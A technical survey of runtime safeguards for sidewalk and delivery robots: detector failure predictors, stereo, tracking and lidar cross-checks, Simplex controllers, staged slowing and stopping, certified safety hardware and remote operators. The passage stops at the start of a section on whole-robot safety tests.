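Training a failure predictor takes four steps:

1. Train the detector and freeze its parameters.
2. Run it on labelled images that were not in its training data, because it makes too few mistakes on familiar ones.
3. Compare its boxes with the true boxes and mark each frame in which an object has no matching box.
4. Train a classifier to predict these marks from the detector's activations.

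On the robot, the classifier runs after the detector and warns when its output exceeds a threshold.

Each layer of the detector produces many grids of activations, called channels, and each channel responds to a different pattern. Most predictors reduce a channel to its average over the whole image, which discards position. One person usually covers too little of the frame to change these averages much. The predictor therefore probably learns which scenes are difficult, such as dark or crowded streets, and not where the detector has missed a person.

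Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub built an early predictor of this kind in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020). They calculated mAP for each frame and marked the frames with the lowest scores as failures. Their classifier received the average, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of Faster R-CNN's feature-extracting network. Its AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher warning score than a random good frame, was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the training and test images came from the same collection, either KITTI or BDD100k.

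On KITTI, simply counting the boxes in a frame predicted failure about as well as the trained predictor did. With one version of the detector, the count had an AUROC of 0.11 when a high count was treated as the sign of failure. Treating a low count as the sign would give 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the trained predictor. The count was much less useful on BDD100k.

Because mAP can hide individual misses, *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) marks a frame as a failure if any vehicle or person has no matching box. Its predictor averages the channels of four layers instead of one, and a small attention network learns how much weight to give each. The table compares the predictor's AUROC with that of predictors using only the detector's confidence scores or only its last layer.

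| Detector and images | Confidence scores | Last layer | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100k | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA scored highest every time, but on the more varied BDD100k images it beat the better alternative by less than 0.02. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, weighting all four layers equally gave a score of 0.820, so a little over half of LFA's gain over the last-layer predictor came from using more layers. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee fewer missed failures at the chosen threshold. With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the failures, compared with 6% for the last-layer predictor.

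A single frame may not show that a scene is becoming harder, such as when a parked van gradually hides a pedestrian. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tracks the detector's activations over time, although its detector uses lidar rather than a camera. Each channel is summarised with five statistics, and a small network takes four of these summaries, covering 1.5 seconds, as input. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

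Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes a high score more likely. A version of TRIM that predicted failures 1.5 seconds ahead still reached 0.687, but some of those failures may have been misses that had already begun. Camera detectors also have channels, so developers could try the same method on them, but the small gain may not carry over.

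### Comparing the detector with a larger network

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, add information that the detector doesn't have. They compare the activations of YOLOv8l, a large camera detector, with the output of DINO, a general vision network trained without labels. Small networks convert each into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and the safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

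score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training raises the score for images in which YOLO found every person and lowers it for images in which it missed someone. Zimmermann and colleagues also expect unfamiliar images to score low, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

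They trained the predictor on about 58,000 COCO photographs of people and tested it on 2,693 others. They set the threshold so that the predictor would reject 5% of the images in which YOLO had found everyone. YOLO found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of those in the images the predictor accepted. The predictor raises the percentage only by rejecting many of the images in which YOLO missed someone, and YOLO still missed about one person in six in the accepted images.

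The new predictor had an AUROC of 0.929, while three methods that detect unfamiliar activations scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. Those methods were trained only on images without misses, so the comparison favours the new predictor. A fairer comparison is with classifiers trained on the same labels. One that used only DINO's output raised the share of people found to 69.1%, and one combining DINO with YOLO's activations raised it to 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining the two networks, and the angle adds little.

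### Unfamiliar scenes

A delivery robot will drive through streets that appear in neither the detector's nor the predictor's training images. Keser and Knoll tested LFA on KITTI and BDD100k separately, and Yatbaz and colleagues used a single dataset throughout, so neither study shows how well its predictor works in a new place.

The 2020 predictor gave mixed results when its developers tried this. After training on KITTI, it still had an AUROC above 0.82 on BDD100k. After training on BDD100k, its AUROC on KITTI was 0.70 with one version of the detector and 0.59 with the other. In the weaker case it still caught 81% of the failures, which sounds good until one considers the false alarms. Lowering the threshold can only increase both the share of failures caught and the share of good frames that trigger a warning, so

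AUROC ≥ share of failures caught × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With an AUROC of 0.587 and 81.4% of failures caught, the false-alarm rate must have been at least 28%.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested their predictor on six kinds of unfamiliar images, using the same threshold. Five kinds were artistic, such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos, and are weak evidence for how the predictor would work on a robot on a pavement. In the sixth, pictures of bad weather, the detector found 66.1% of people across all images and 71.4% in the accepted ones. Across all six kinds, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In their conclusion, they give 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which these results contradict.

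### Cost on a small computer

LFA has 1.8 million parameters, which take about 7 MB at 32 bits. Keser and Knoll report that it runs in under a millisecond. TRIM's best version has about 420,000 parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU, excluding the time to extract the activations and calculate the statistics. Neither study tested on a small robot's computer, but even ten times these running times would add little to a detector that takes 80 milliseconds. Developers would have to make the detector output its internal activations, which can slow a network compiled for speed. If they quantize the detector, they should train the predictor on the quantized version's activations.

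Knowledge-guided prediction needs far more computation, because DINO has to process every image that the robot checks. DINO's 86 million parameters take 172 MB at 16 bits, which would fit in the memory left on the warehouse rover's Jetson Nano. Processing time is a bigger problem than memory, because DINO divides a 518 × 518 image into about 1,000 patches and applies most of its parameters to each one. This takes almost 90 billion multiplications, several times as many as a compact YOLO detector needs.

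Zimmermann and colleagues name this delay as a limitation but do not measure it. They suggest checking only some frames. If a robot that processes 12.5 frames per second checked every tenth one, 0.8 seconds would pass between checks, which is almost the maximum delay allowable for the sidewalk robot in the earlier example.

### Why most warnings are false

Suppose 1% of frames contain a dangerous miss, and a predictor catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 frames, it produces

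correct warnings = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false warnings = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of warnings that are right = 90 / 585 ≈ 15%

At 20 frames per second, that is about one false warning every second. A robot that stopped for each of them would hardly move.

The published predictors can do much worse. When set to catch 90% of failures, TRIM's best version gave false alarms on 64% of good frames. If 1% of frames contained a dangerous miss, only 1.4% of its warnings would be right, and it would produce almost 13 false warnings per second. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM only as a supplement to other evidence. LFA missed only 3% of Faster R-CNN's failures on BDD100k, but its AUROC of 0.716 implies a false-alarm rate of at least 26%.

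Test results can hide this problem because failures are much more common in the tests. About 15% of the frames in TRIM's test were failures. For DETR on KITTI, the published scores imply that more than half of the frames were failures, although Keser and Knoll describe failure frames as few. When most frames are failures, even a predictor that always warns is usually right.

Many of those failures would not endanger anyone near a small robot. LFA's labels, like mAP, do not depend on how far away the missed object is. Developers of a sidewalk robot should mark only the frames in which the detector misses someone within stopping distance. They would then need many more labelled images, because such misses are rare.

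### Requiring several warnings in a row

A robot can also ignore isolated warnings. If false warnings occur independently with probability p per frame, the average wait for n in a row is

(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ × (1 − p)) frames

For p = 0.05 and n = 3, this gives about 8,400 frames, or seven minutes at 20 frames per second. The table shows the effect on the sidewalk robot, which moves at 2.2 m/s. The last column gives the chance that the predictor warns in all of the first n frames with a dangerous miss, in which case the robot reacts without further delay.

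| Warnings required | Time between false stops | Added delay | Extra distance | Chance of prompt reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0 ms | 0 cm | 90% |
| 2 | 21 seconds | 50 ms | 11 cm | 81% |
| 3 | 7 minutes | 100 ms | 22 cm | 73% |
| 4 | 2.3 hours | 150 ms | 33 cm | 66% |

Real frames are not independent, so requiring three warnings is a worse compromise than it appears. A mural that confuses the predictor will probably do so for as long as it is in view. Suppose false warnings occur 5% of the time, in episodes of two seconds, or 40 frames. An episode then begins every 40 seconds on average, and requiring three warnings prevents almost none of the stops.

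Missed warnings cluster in the same way. A predictor that fails to react to a dark coat in one frame will probably fail in the next, so the 10% of misses it doesn't catch may include some people it never warns about. Developers therefore need to count false stops per hour and missed people per encounter on continuous recordings, because these numbers can't be calculated from per-frame rates.

### Checks that need no second network

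Besides noticing when a tracked person loses their box, a robot with two cameras side by side can compare the detections from both. The same person appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between cameras / distance to the person

With a focal length of 554 pixels and cameras 6 cm apart, a person two metres away shifts by about 17 pixels between the two images. The software moves each box from the right image by the appropriate amount and checks for a matching box in the left image. If there is no match, the detector may have missed someone.

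Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, measured both checks on cars. A lost track or a missing match can also come from a tracking error or a false box, so they trained a simple classifier to separate real misses from these errors using the size, position and overlap of the boxes. The table gives the average precision of the suspected misses on KITTI, with the range across three detectors.

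| Check | Every mismatch counts as a miss | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished track | 0.65–0.87 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Two cameras | 0.54–0.81 | 0.77–0.88 |

Ramanagopal and colleagues had trained everything on images from a video game, so these results on real streets are better evidence for unfamiliar scenes than LFA or TRIM provides. However, the scores cover only suspected misses, so a car that the detector never found in either camera doesn't lower them. When the researchers added the missing boxes back, F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by only 0.9 to 4.2 points.

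The two checks mostly find different errors. With one detector, tracking flagged 1,335 suspected misses and the second camera flagged 1,509, but only 493 were flagged by both. Tracking needs less extra computation because most robots already do it, and the classifier adds about 5 milliseconds. The camera check runs the detector on two images, which could double the detection time.

A robot that repeats its routes can also learn where its detector tends to fail. Ramanagopal and colleagues found that several intersections in Oxford had about twice the error rate of seemingly similar ones. A 2021 survey by Rahman and colleagues describes a robot that used earlier visits to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work at each place, and drove itself only where the predicted performance was good enough. This method needs almost no extra computation, but it doesn't help on streets the robot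 hasn't visited.

### Obstacles without a box

A range sensor can reveal people whom the detector has never found. It measures where an obstacle is but usually not what it is, so an obstacle without a detection box could be a missed person or a wall. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) solves this by ignoring the type of object. Its software finds obstacles in lidar data using simple geometry, without a neural network. If the car could hit an obstacle before stopping and the detector has not reported that obstacle, the car brakes.

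Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar software on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 posed a collision risk. The software found 7,402 of these by the automatic criteria. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the software had missed none, because 153 had inaccurate labels and the software had split the remaining ten into several pieces. Many of the 7,565 are the same objects in successive frames, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be with 7,565 different objects.

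They had also excluded over 5,000 objects that were too close to the car for the method to work. Close objects matter most to a slow robot, so it would need a sensor mounted low enough to cover the ground just in front of it. Fog also shortens the lidar's range.

The software took 40 milliseconds on one processor core of a Jetson Xavier, with 169,600 points per scan. A small robot's lidar typically produces far fewer points, so this check is more practical than running DINO. It may still cause needless stops, since it also counts bushes and kerbs as obstacles. Bansal and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers only missed obstacles.

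### When the monitor and the detector fail together

Suppose a detector misses 10% of people and a second network also misses 10%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share missed by both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.054 = 6.4%, so the second network prevents only about a third of the misses.

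A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for similar networks. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting values, and even the most different ones had correlations close to 0.6. Training could force the average correlation to zero, but this made the individual networks less accurate. They ran small academic tests on handwritten characters and tiny pictures, so the correlation for pedestrian detectors could be higher or lower.

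A failure predictor's catch rate already includes this effect, because developers measure it on frames in which the detector failed. But the rate applies only to the conditions they tested. If mud hides a pedestrian or the camera repeats an old frame, both the detector and the predictor receive an image that looks like an ordinary empty street. Adding DINO doesn't help, because no network can detect a person who is absent from the image.

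A second camera can reveal mud on the first camera's lens, but darkness affects both. A lidar shares fewer weaknesses with the camera, but heavy rain or dust can degrade both at the same time, and an overloaded computer can delay both. In one of Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, networks that viewed a three-dimensional digit from different sides made less similar errors, but the errors were still not independent.

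The comparison also depends on the sensors staying aligned. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* cites work on sensors that shift out of position because of vibration and heat. If a robot's camera turns by 3 degrees, its detection boxes move by 29 pixels, about the width of a torso ten metres away. The software may then brake because it wrongly concludes that the detector missed someone, or overlook a real miss because it matches the missed person to the box of someone walking beside them.

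## Slowing, stopping and switching to a simpler controller

A robot's response to a suspected detector failure can range from slowing down to cutting power to its motors. Image monitors and failure predictors produce too many false warnings for the robot to stop at every one, so its response needs to become more severe as the evidence of failure gets stronger. The robot also needs a safe way to return to normal driving.

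### From slowing down to cutting the power

The mildest response is to slow down. This shortens the stopping distance, reduces motion blur and gives the detector more frames of each person before the robot reaches them.

The robot can also keep a larger distance from people and from doorways. Suppose someone walks towards the robot's path at speed w while the robot reacts for t seconds and then brakes from speed v with deceleration a. Before the robot stands still, the person covers

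w × (t + v / a)

If a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and the robot brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.4 metres of clearance to the side. At 0.5 m/s it needs about 1.05 metres. Many pavements are too narrow for this, so the robot also has to slow down.

If the camera fails but a range sensor still works, the robot can switch to that sensor, but it then has to treat every obstacle as a person. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, used a lidar that scans in 16 layers, only about five of which hit an adult at ten metres. The person labelling the data could hardly recognise anyone at that distance from a single scan, but five layers are enough for the robot to detect an obstacle and brake.

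The next response is to ask a remote operator. This usually includes a stop, because on a pavement the robot should stand still while it waits for an answer. The most severe response is to cut the motor power, which works even if faulty software keeps commanding the wheels to turn. But a robot without power can roll, and on a 5% slope gravity accelerates it at up to 0.5 m/s², so it needs a brake that engages when power is lost.

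### A speed limit from the detection range

Let R be the distance within which the robot dependably detects people. The robot must be able to stop within R, so its highest safe speed satisfies

vt + v² / (2a) = R

Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2atv − 2aR = 0, and the positive solution is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, a range of 2 metres allows

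v = −1 + √(1 + 8) = 2.0 m/s

and a range of 1 metre allows about 1.2 m/s. This assumes that the person stands still. If they keep walking towards the robot at speed w until it stops, the limit becomes

v = −(at + w) + √((at + w)² + 2a(R − wt))

| Range R | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.6 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
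| 5 m | 3.6 m/s | 2.4 m/s |

If the range R is below 0.7 metres, the approaching person covers all of it during the delay, and the robot cannot avoid contact at any speed. If the robot is barely moving, though, the contact would come from the person walking into it. Subtracting half a metre from R before calculating the speed leaves a gap of that size.

The speed limit also depends on the delay and the deceleration. With a range of 2 metres and a person standing still, doubling the delay to one second lowers the limit from 2.0 to about 1.5 m/s. If the delay stays at half a second but a wet slope halves the deceleration, the limit falls to about 1.6 m/s.

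### Estimating the range when the image is poor

For a lidar, R can follow from geometry. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar method that provably finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. The range for an obstacle of height y is therefore (y − b) / k. If k were 0.05 and b were 0.1 metres, the method would find an obstacle 60 cm tall up to 10 metres away, but one 30 cm tall only up to 4 metres away. The vehicle's maximum safe speed follows from this range. The proof assumes a working sensor.

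A neural network comes with no such proof, so developers have to measure its range. They could record people approaching the robot in many conditions, measure the distances with a lidar and group the approaches by the image monitor's score. For each group, R is the distance within which the detector found, say, 99% of the people. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people in a group, developers would need it to find all of 299 people, not counting repeated frames of the same person. A detector that missed 1% would find all 299 with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

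A rougher estimate uses the smallest height in pixels at which the detector is dependable:

R = focal length in pixels × real height / smallest dependable height in pixels

If the network input has a focal length of 222 pixels and the detector needs a child 1.1 metres tall to span 40 pixels in height by day, R is 6.1 metres. If it needs 120 pixels at night, R falls to 2 metres, and the robot has to slow to 0.9 m/s to allow for a child approaching at adult walking speed.

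Both estimates depend on the monitor that judges the image. The runway monitor mostly failed to detect frosted-glass blur, so such blur would leave R far too large. The robot could also record how far away each person was when the detector first drew a box around them. If that distance drops from 8 to 3 metres during an evening, R has probably shrunk. However, the record leaves out people who were never detected, so the robot should use it only to lower R.

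### Entering and leaving each response

A state machine defines what the robot does in each state and what makes it change state. The following example would suit a sidewalk robot with a camera and a range sensor.

| State | Behaviour | Enters when | Leaves when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drives at up to 2.2 m/s if R allows it | All checks pass | A check fails |
| Slow | Obeys the lower limit for a smaller R and keeps more distance | The image is poor or results arrive late | Five seconds with few warnings |
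| Range sensor only | Drives at up to 0.5 m/s and treats every obstacle as a person | The image is unusable or the detector has crashed | The camera and detector pass a self-test |
| Stopped | Brakes and holds its position | An obstacle is too close or both sensors are unreliable | The path is clear for five seconds and a sensor works, or an operator approves |
| Locked | Cuts motor power and applies the brake | The robot keeps moving after a stop command, or someone presses the emergency stop | A person inspects and resets the robot |

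The robot can move down several rows at once but should move back up only one row at a time. At 0.5 m/s, it needs a sensing range of about 1.4 metres to stop for someone walking towards it. Many range sensors can provide this.

The exits need a delay because a reading close to a threshold would otherwise make the robot start and stop repeatedly. Using two thresholds also helps, so the robot could, for example, slow down when R falls below 2 metres and speed up only when R exceeds 2.5 metres.

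Slowing down can also hide the problem that caused it. If the robot stops because its own turning blurred the image, the blur disappears. If the computer was overheating, it may cool while the robot waits. If the robot then returned to full speed without a delay, it would run into the same problem again. Other faults, such as a brake failure, need a person to reset them, because standing still doesn't show that the brakes work.

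The exit condition mustn't be too strict either. Suppose the monitor gives independent false warnings on 5% of frames, at 12.5 frames per second. If the robot has to wait for 62 frames in a row without a warning, or about five seconds, the average wait is

(1 − 0.95⁶²) / (0.95⁶² × 0.05) ≈ 461 frames

or 37 seconds. Allowing warnings on up to 10% of the frames would let the robot recover much sooner.

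### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has two controllers and a monitor that decides which one drives. The untrusted controller, often a neural network, drives well most of the time. The trusted controller is simple enough for developers to verify. Lui Sha pioneered the design so that engineers could try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Later uses include automatic landing of an F-16 and collision avoidance for remote-controlled cars (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019, *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*).

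Developers have to verify only the monitor and the trusted controller. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the untrusted one does. On a delivery robot, for example, its only function could be to brake.

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. If the trusted controller recovers by braking, the free distance ahead must be longer than the stopping distance at the switch, so the speed limit above marks the boundary. The monitor also has to account for where the robot could be at the next check, because the untrusted controller can cross the boundary between checks. At 2.2 m/s and ten checks per second, the robot moves 22 cm from one check to the next.

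For other machines, the boundary is harder to find. Nesti and colleagues first tried Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. They describe its state x with two angles and two speeds, and approximate the recoverable states by

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix that an optimisation program chose to make this region as large as possible. The value is 0 when the rod is balanced and rises to 1 at the boundary. The monitor switches to the trusted controller at 1 but returns to the neural network only below 0.1. In one test, a push sent the rod towards a fall under the network's control, and the trusted controller caught it. The monitor did not look ahead. Nesti and colleagues never saw this cause a problem, since their region was smaller than the true one, but they advise designers to consider it.

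If the safe region is too small, the monitor intervenes too early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a mobile robot that switches between several trusted controllers as conditions change, which leaves the untrusted controller more freedom. They report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

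### Two isolated domains on a rover

Nesti and colleagues then used Simplex on a Scout Mini, a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A program called a hypervisor divided the rover's chip into the two isolated parts, or domains, described earlier. The untrusted domain had the neural network, the camera and internet access. The trusted domain had the lidar, the motors, the monitor and the simple controller, but no internet access. Every command from the neural network had to pass through the trusted domain to reach the wheels.

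Ten times a second, the trusted domain read the lidar, discarded points above the rover's height of half a metre and calculated three distances, one ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The monitor compared them with three safety zones:

- In the outermost zone, it limited the speed to 1.5 m/s.
- In the middle zone, it limited the speed to 1 m/s.
- In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

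Outside the zones, the network drove without restriction. Nesti and colleagues chose the two speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slid on the smooth corridor floor.

The rover went through four tests. In the first, it was commanded to drive at a wall at close to top speed, and the zones slowed and stopped it before it hit the wall. In the second, the network drove a 20-metre course with two turns without a safety stop. In the third, a cardboard box was thrown in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In the fourth, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast, and the monitor repeatedly limited its speed, but the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

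The isolation added almost no delay. More than 99% of 10,000 messages made the round trip between the two domains within 10 microseconds. The whole cycle, including the network, met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 measurements.

These results support the zones and the isolation, but they give little evidence about camera-based detection. The network received only the three lidar distances, and the rover used its camera only to find a QR code at the end of the corridor. The network also had only two hidden layers of 100 units, and an object detector would put much more load on the chip's shared parts. The rover's trusted domain ran a reduced version of Linux, whose timing is harder to guarantee than that of the real-time system on the pendulum.

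The monitor is easy to verify because it needs only the distance to an obstacle. It doesn't check whether the network is uncertain or its input unfamiliar, which Nesti and colleagues left to future work. Both the network and the monitor depend on the lidar, so if it fails to register a glass door or a low obstacle, neither will react.

The side zones offer less protection than the front zone. Nesti and colleagues made them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack exceeded that speed, so one completed course is weak evidence that the side zones would prevent a collision at 2 m/s.

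### Gentler interventions

Abrupt switching can make a robot jerk or swerve. Ramakrishna and colleagues tried mixing the two controllers' commands instead:

command = W₁ × untrusted command + W₂ × trusted command

with W₁ + W₂ = 1. On a small car with a Raspberry Pi 3, a learning program adjusted the weights while the car drove. The car left its indoor track 60% less often than with the neural network alone and also drove faster, at 0.4 m/s.

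Mixing two controllers' commands suits lane keeping but can be dangerous near people. If one controller steers left around a pedestrian and the other steers right, the average sends the robot straight toward the pedestrian. If one commands 2 m/s and the other commands a stop, equal weights give 1 m/s. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations of their limits. Their trusted controller also relied on the camera, so darkness could disable both controllers.

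*Synergistic Simplex* keeps the override but uses it less often. When the lidar method finds an obstacle that the learned software missed, the safety software first sends the obstacle's position to the planner so that it can plan a new route. It brakes only if the new route is also unsafe. It can also ignore obstacles far to the side. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane.

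The safety software relies on a learned lane detector to locate the lanes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if either the lane detector or the obstacle detector works and its output doesn't depend on the other. If both fail, the car is less safe than with a lidar check that ignores lanes. On a small robot, the two detectors would probably share one camera, so a poor image could make both fail. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it doesn't extend to a pedestrian who steps in front of the robot.

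### Speed caps, hold-to-run switches and relays

Some safeguards need no second controller. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes OpenPodcar2, a one-passenger vehicle. Its firmware, the low-level software that controls the motors, limits the vehicle to 0.2 m/s whatever the planner commands. The passenger also has to hold down a switch, and releasing it immediately cuts the motor power.

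In the experiment, 27 people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. The software removed pedestrians from the depth images used for navigation, so the vehicle's usual obstacle avoidance could not protect them. Nobody was hit, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger and would otherwise have behaved less aggressively.

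The switch works because the vehicle's speed is capped at 0.2 m/s. If the passenger takes one second to react and the vehicle then brakes at 2 m/s², it stops within 21 cm. At 2.2 m/s, it would need 3.4 metres. But a 500-metre delivery takes 42 minutes at 0.2 m/s, instead of four at 2.2 m/s. Such a low cap suits experiments and the last metre before an obstacle better than a whole journey.

*A.U.R.A. (Autonomous Undercar Risk Avoidance)*, a student project by Dinh, Benamar Hlimi and colleagues, uses a relay, an electrically controlled switch, to keep a battery-powered ride-on car from starting while an animal is underneath. Two cameras look under the car, and a YOLOv11 detector runs on a Raspberry Pi 5. The relay connects the motors to the battery only after the detector has found nothing for five seconds. If a camera disconnects, the detector crashes or a message goes missing, the motors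 stay off.

This is a good default, but it doesn't cover a missed animal, because the detector's output is then the same as for an empty space. The detector's recall was 92.1%, below the target of more than 95%. Checking five seconds of images would greatly reduce the risk if misses were independent, but a cat behind a wheel may stay hidden the whole time. A relay's contacts can also weld together and leave the motors connected, so safety circuits often use two relays in series and check both.

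Dinh and colleagues had tested the relay on its own and the software with simulated detections, but not yet the complete system on the car. They switch the interlock off above 1 mile per hour to avoid sudden stops while driving. A sidewalk robot could use the same idea after every stop, when a child may be crouching too close for the main camera to see.

### Safety controllers and certified sensors

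Larger machines often use a separate safety controller, a computer built and certified to stop a machine reliably. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours, and at level e below one per ten million hours.

Bell assessed a large orchard robot and concluded that it needed level d or e, depending on how much contact it had with untrained people. The robot took up to 1.4 metres to stop from 1.4 m/s. Bell proposed a level e controller that receives signals from several lidar and camera programs. The simplest detects reflective vests in the lidar data and could run on a microcontroller. Others run neural networks on different processors and with different software, so that one error is less likely to disable them all.

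The controller would also compare the programs' outputs. If a camera program detected a person within four metres but the vest detector found no vest, the robot would stop, because the person may not be wearing one. Missing heartbeat messages would reveal that a program had crashed, and checksums would reveal damaged data. Bumpers, radar and emergency stop buttons would connect to the same controller.

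Bell tested individual detectors but not the complete safety system. The vest detector found everyone wearing a vest within four metres, whereas a camera network for finding people had a recall of 94%. An earlier camera network was right on 99.4% of the test images, but in the orchard it recognised people standing outside the robot's path in only 2 of 300 images. Even a certified controller won't stop the robot for a person whom every program has missed.

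A certified range sensor is easier to justify than a neural network that interprets camera images. Nesti and colleagues note that certified lidars exist and need no learned software to interpret their data. Safety laser scanners, which stop factory machines and driverless forklifts when someone comes too close, typically reach performance level d. Most scan a single flat plane, so they can miss an obstacle above or below it, and many are certified only for indoor use.

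Price is the other obstacle for a small robot. Safety scanners typically cost thousands of dollars, while Ramakrishna and colleagues built their whole car for $518, including a $100 lidar without a safety rating. The certificate also covers only the sensor. The controller, the brakes and the connection between them have to reach the required level too.

### Asking a remote operator

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes that rescue drones ask for help when their vision is unreliable. A drone that finds a possible victim normally starts tracking them and informs the operator. In snowy conditions, if the training data contained little snow, the drone would ask permission before tracking, even if the detector's score was above the threshold. The operator could confirm the sighting, reject it or ask for more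 images. Abraham and colleagues had not fully built or tested the system.

These rules all start with a detection, so a drone that misses the victim does not alert the operator to them. A sidewalk robot should therefore also alert the operator when the image monitor or range sensor gives a warning, even if the detector has found nothing. The operator may not be able to help if the only camera is dirty or blinded by glare, because they see the same poor image.

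Remote operators are also too slow to handle emergency stops. Suppose video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator reacts in one second and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. At 2.2 m/s, the robot travels 2.9 metres before it starts braking and 4.1 metres in total before it stops. If the connection is lost, the delay has no limit, so the robot has to stop by itself before asking the operator what to do.

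Operators' attention is limited too. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to handle them varies widely, a simple model of a queue gives

average wait = average handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

Suppose each robot asks for help four times an hour and each request takes one minute on average. An operator with ten robots is busy two-thirds of the time, and a robot waits an average of two minutes for help. With 14 robots, the average wait is 14 minutes. In practice, requests will cluster because dusk or rain affects the whole fleet at once.

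Abraham and colleagues suggest that when an operator is overloaded, the less urgent drones should operate autonomously until the operator is free. That may be reasonable for a drone searching a river, but a robot that can't determine whether a person is in front of it should keep waiting for the operator.

### The cost of frequent stops

A robot that needlessly brakes from 2.2 m/s at 2 m/s², waits five seconds and accelerates back at 1 m/s² loses about 6.7 seconds. With a false stop after every 21 seconds of driving, as in the earlier example with two warnings in a row, it would lose almost a quarter of its time. If it instead slowed to 1.2 m/s for five seconds, it would lose only about 2.3 seconds, plus a little while changing speed. The shorter delay is a good reason to slow down first if the evidence is weak and the path ahead is clear.

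Stops can also change how people behave. Soni and Fox describe the freezing robot problem, in which pedestrians learn that a robot always yields and step in front of it whenever they like. To avoid this, their vehicle's controller uses a version of the game of chicken. The vehicle becomes more likely to slow down as it approaches a pedestrian, but there is always a small chance that it drives on. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. Their behaviour best fitted a model in which they considered a collision or near-contact as bad as a three-second delay.

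Soni and Fox call this penalty surprisingly small. Pedestrians might behave differently on a street, because in the experiment they knew that a passenger could stop the vehicle and had to take small steps, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. The strategy also requires the vehicle to locate the pedestrian. A robot in any state below "Normal" cannot do this, so it should yield, even if people take advantage of it.

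## What safety tests and street collisions show

Safety tests of whole robots and reports of street collisions come closer to showing how a robot behaves among people than tests of a detector, a monitor or a brake on its own. Such reports and whole-robot tests are scarce for small robots.

### Child-sized figures and a grill leg

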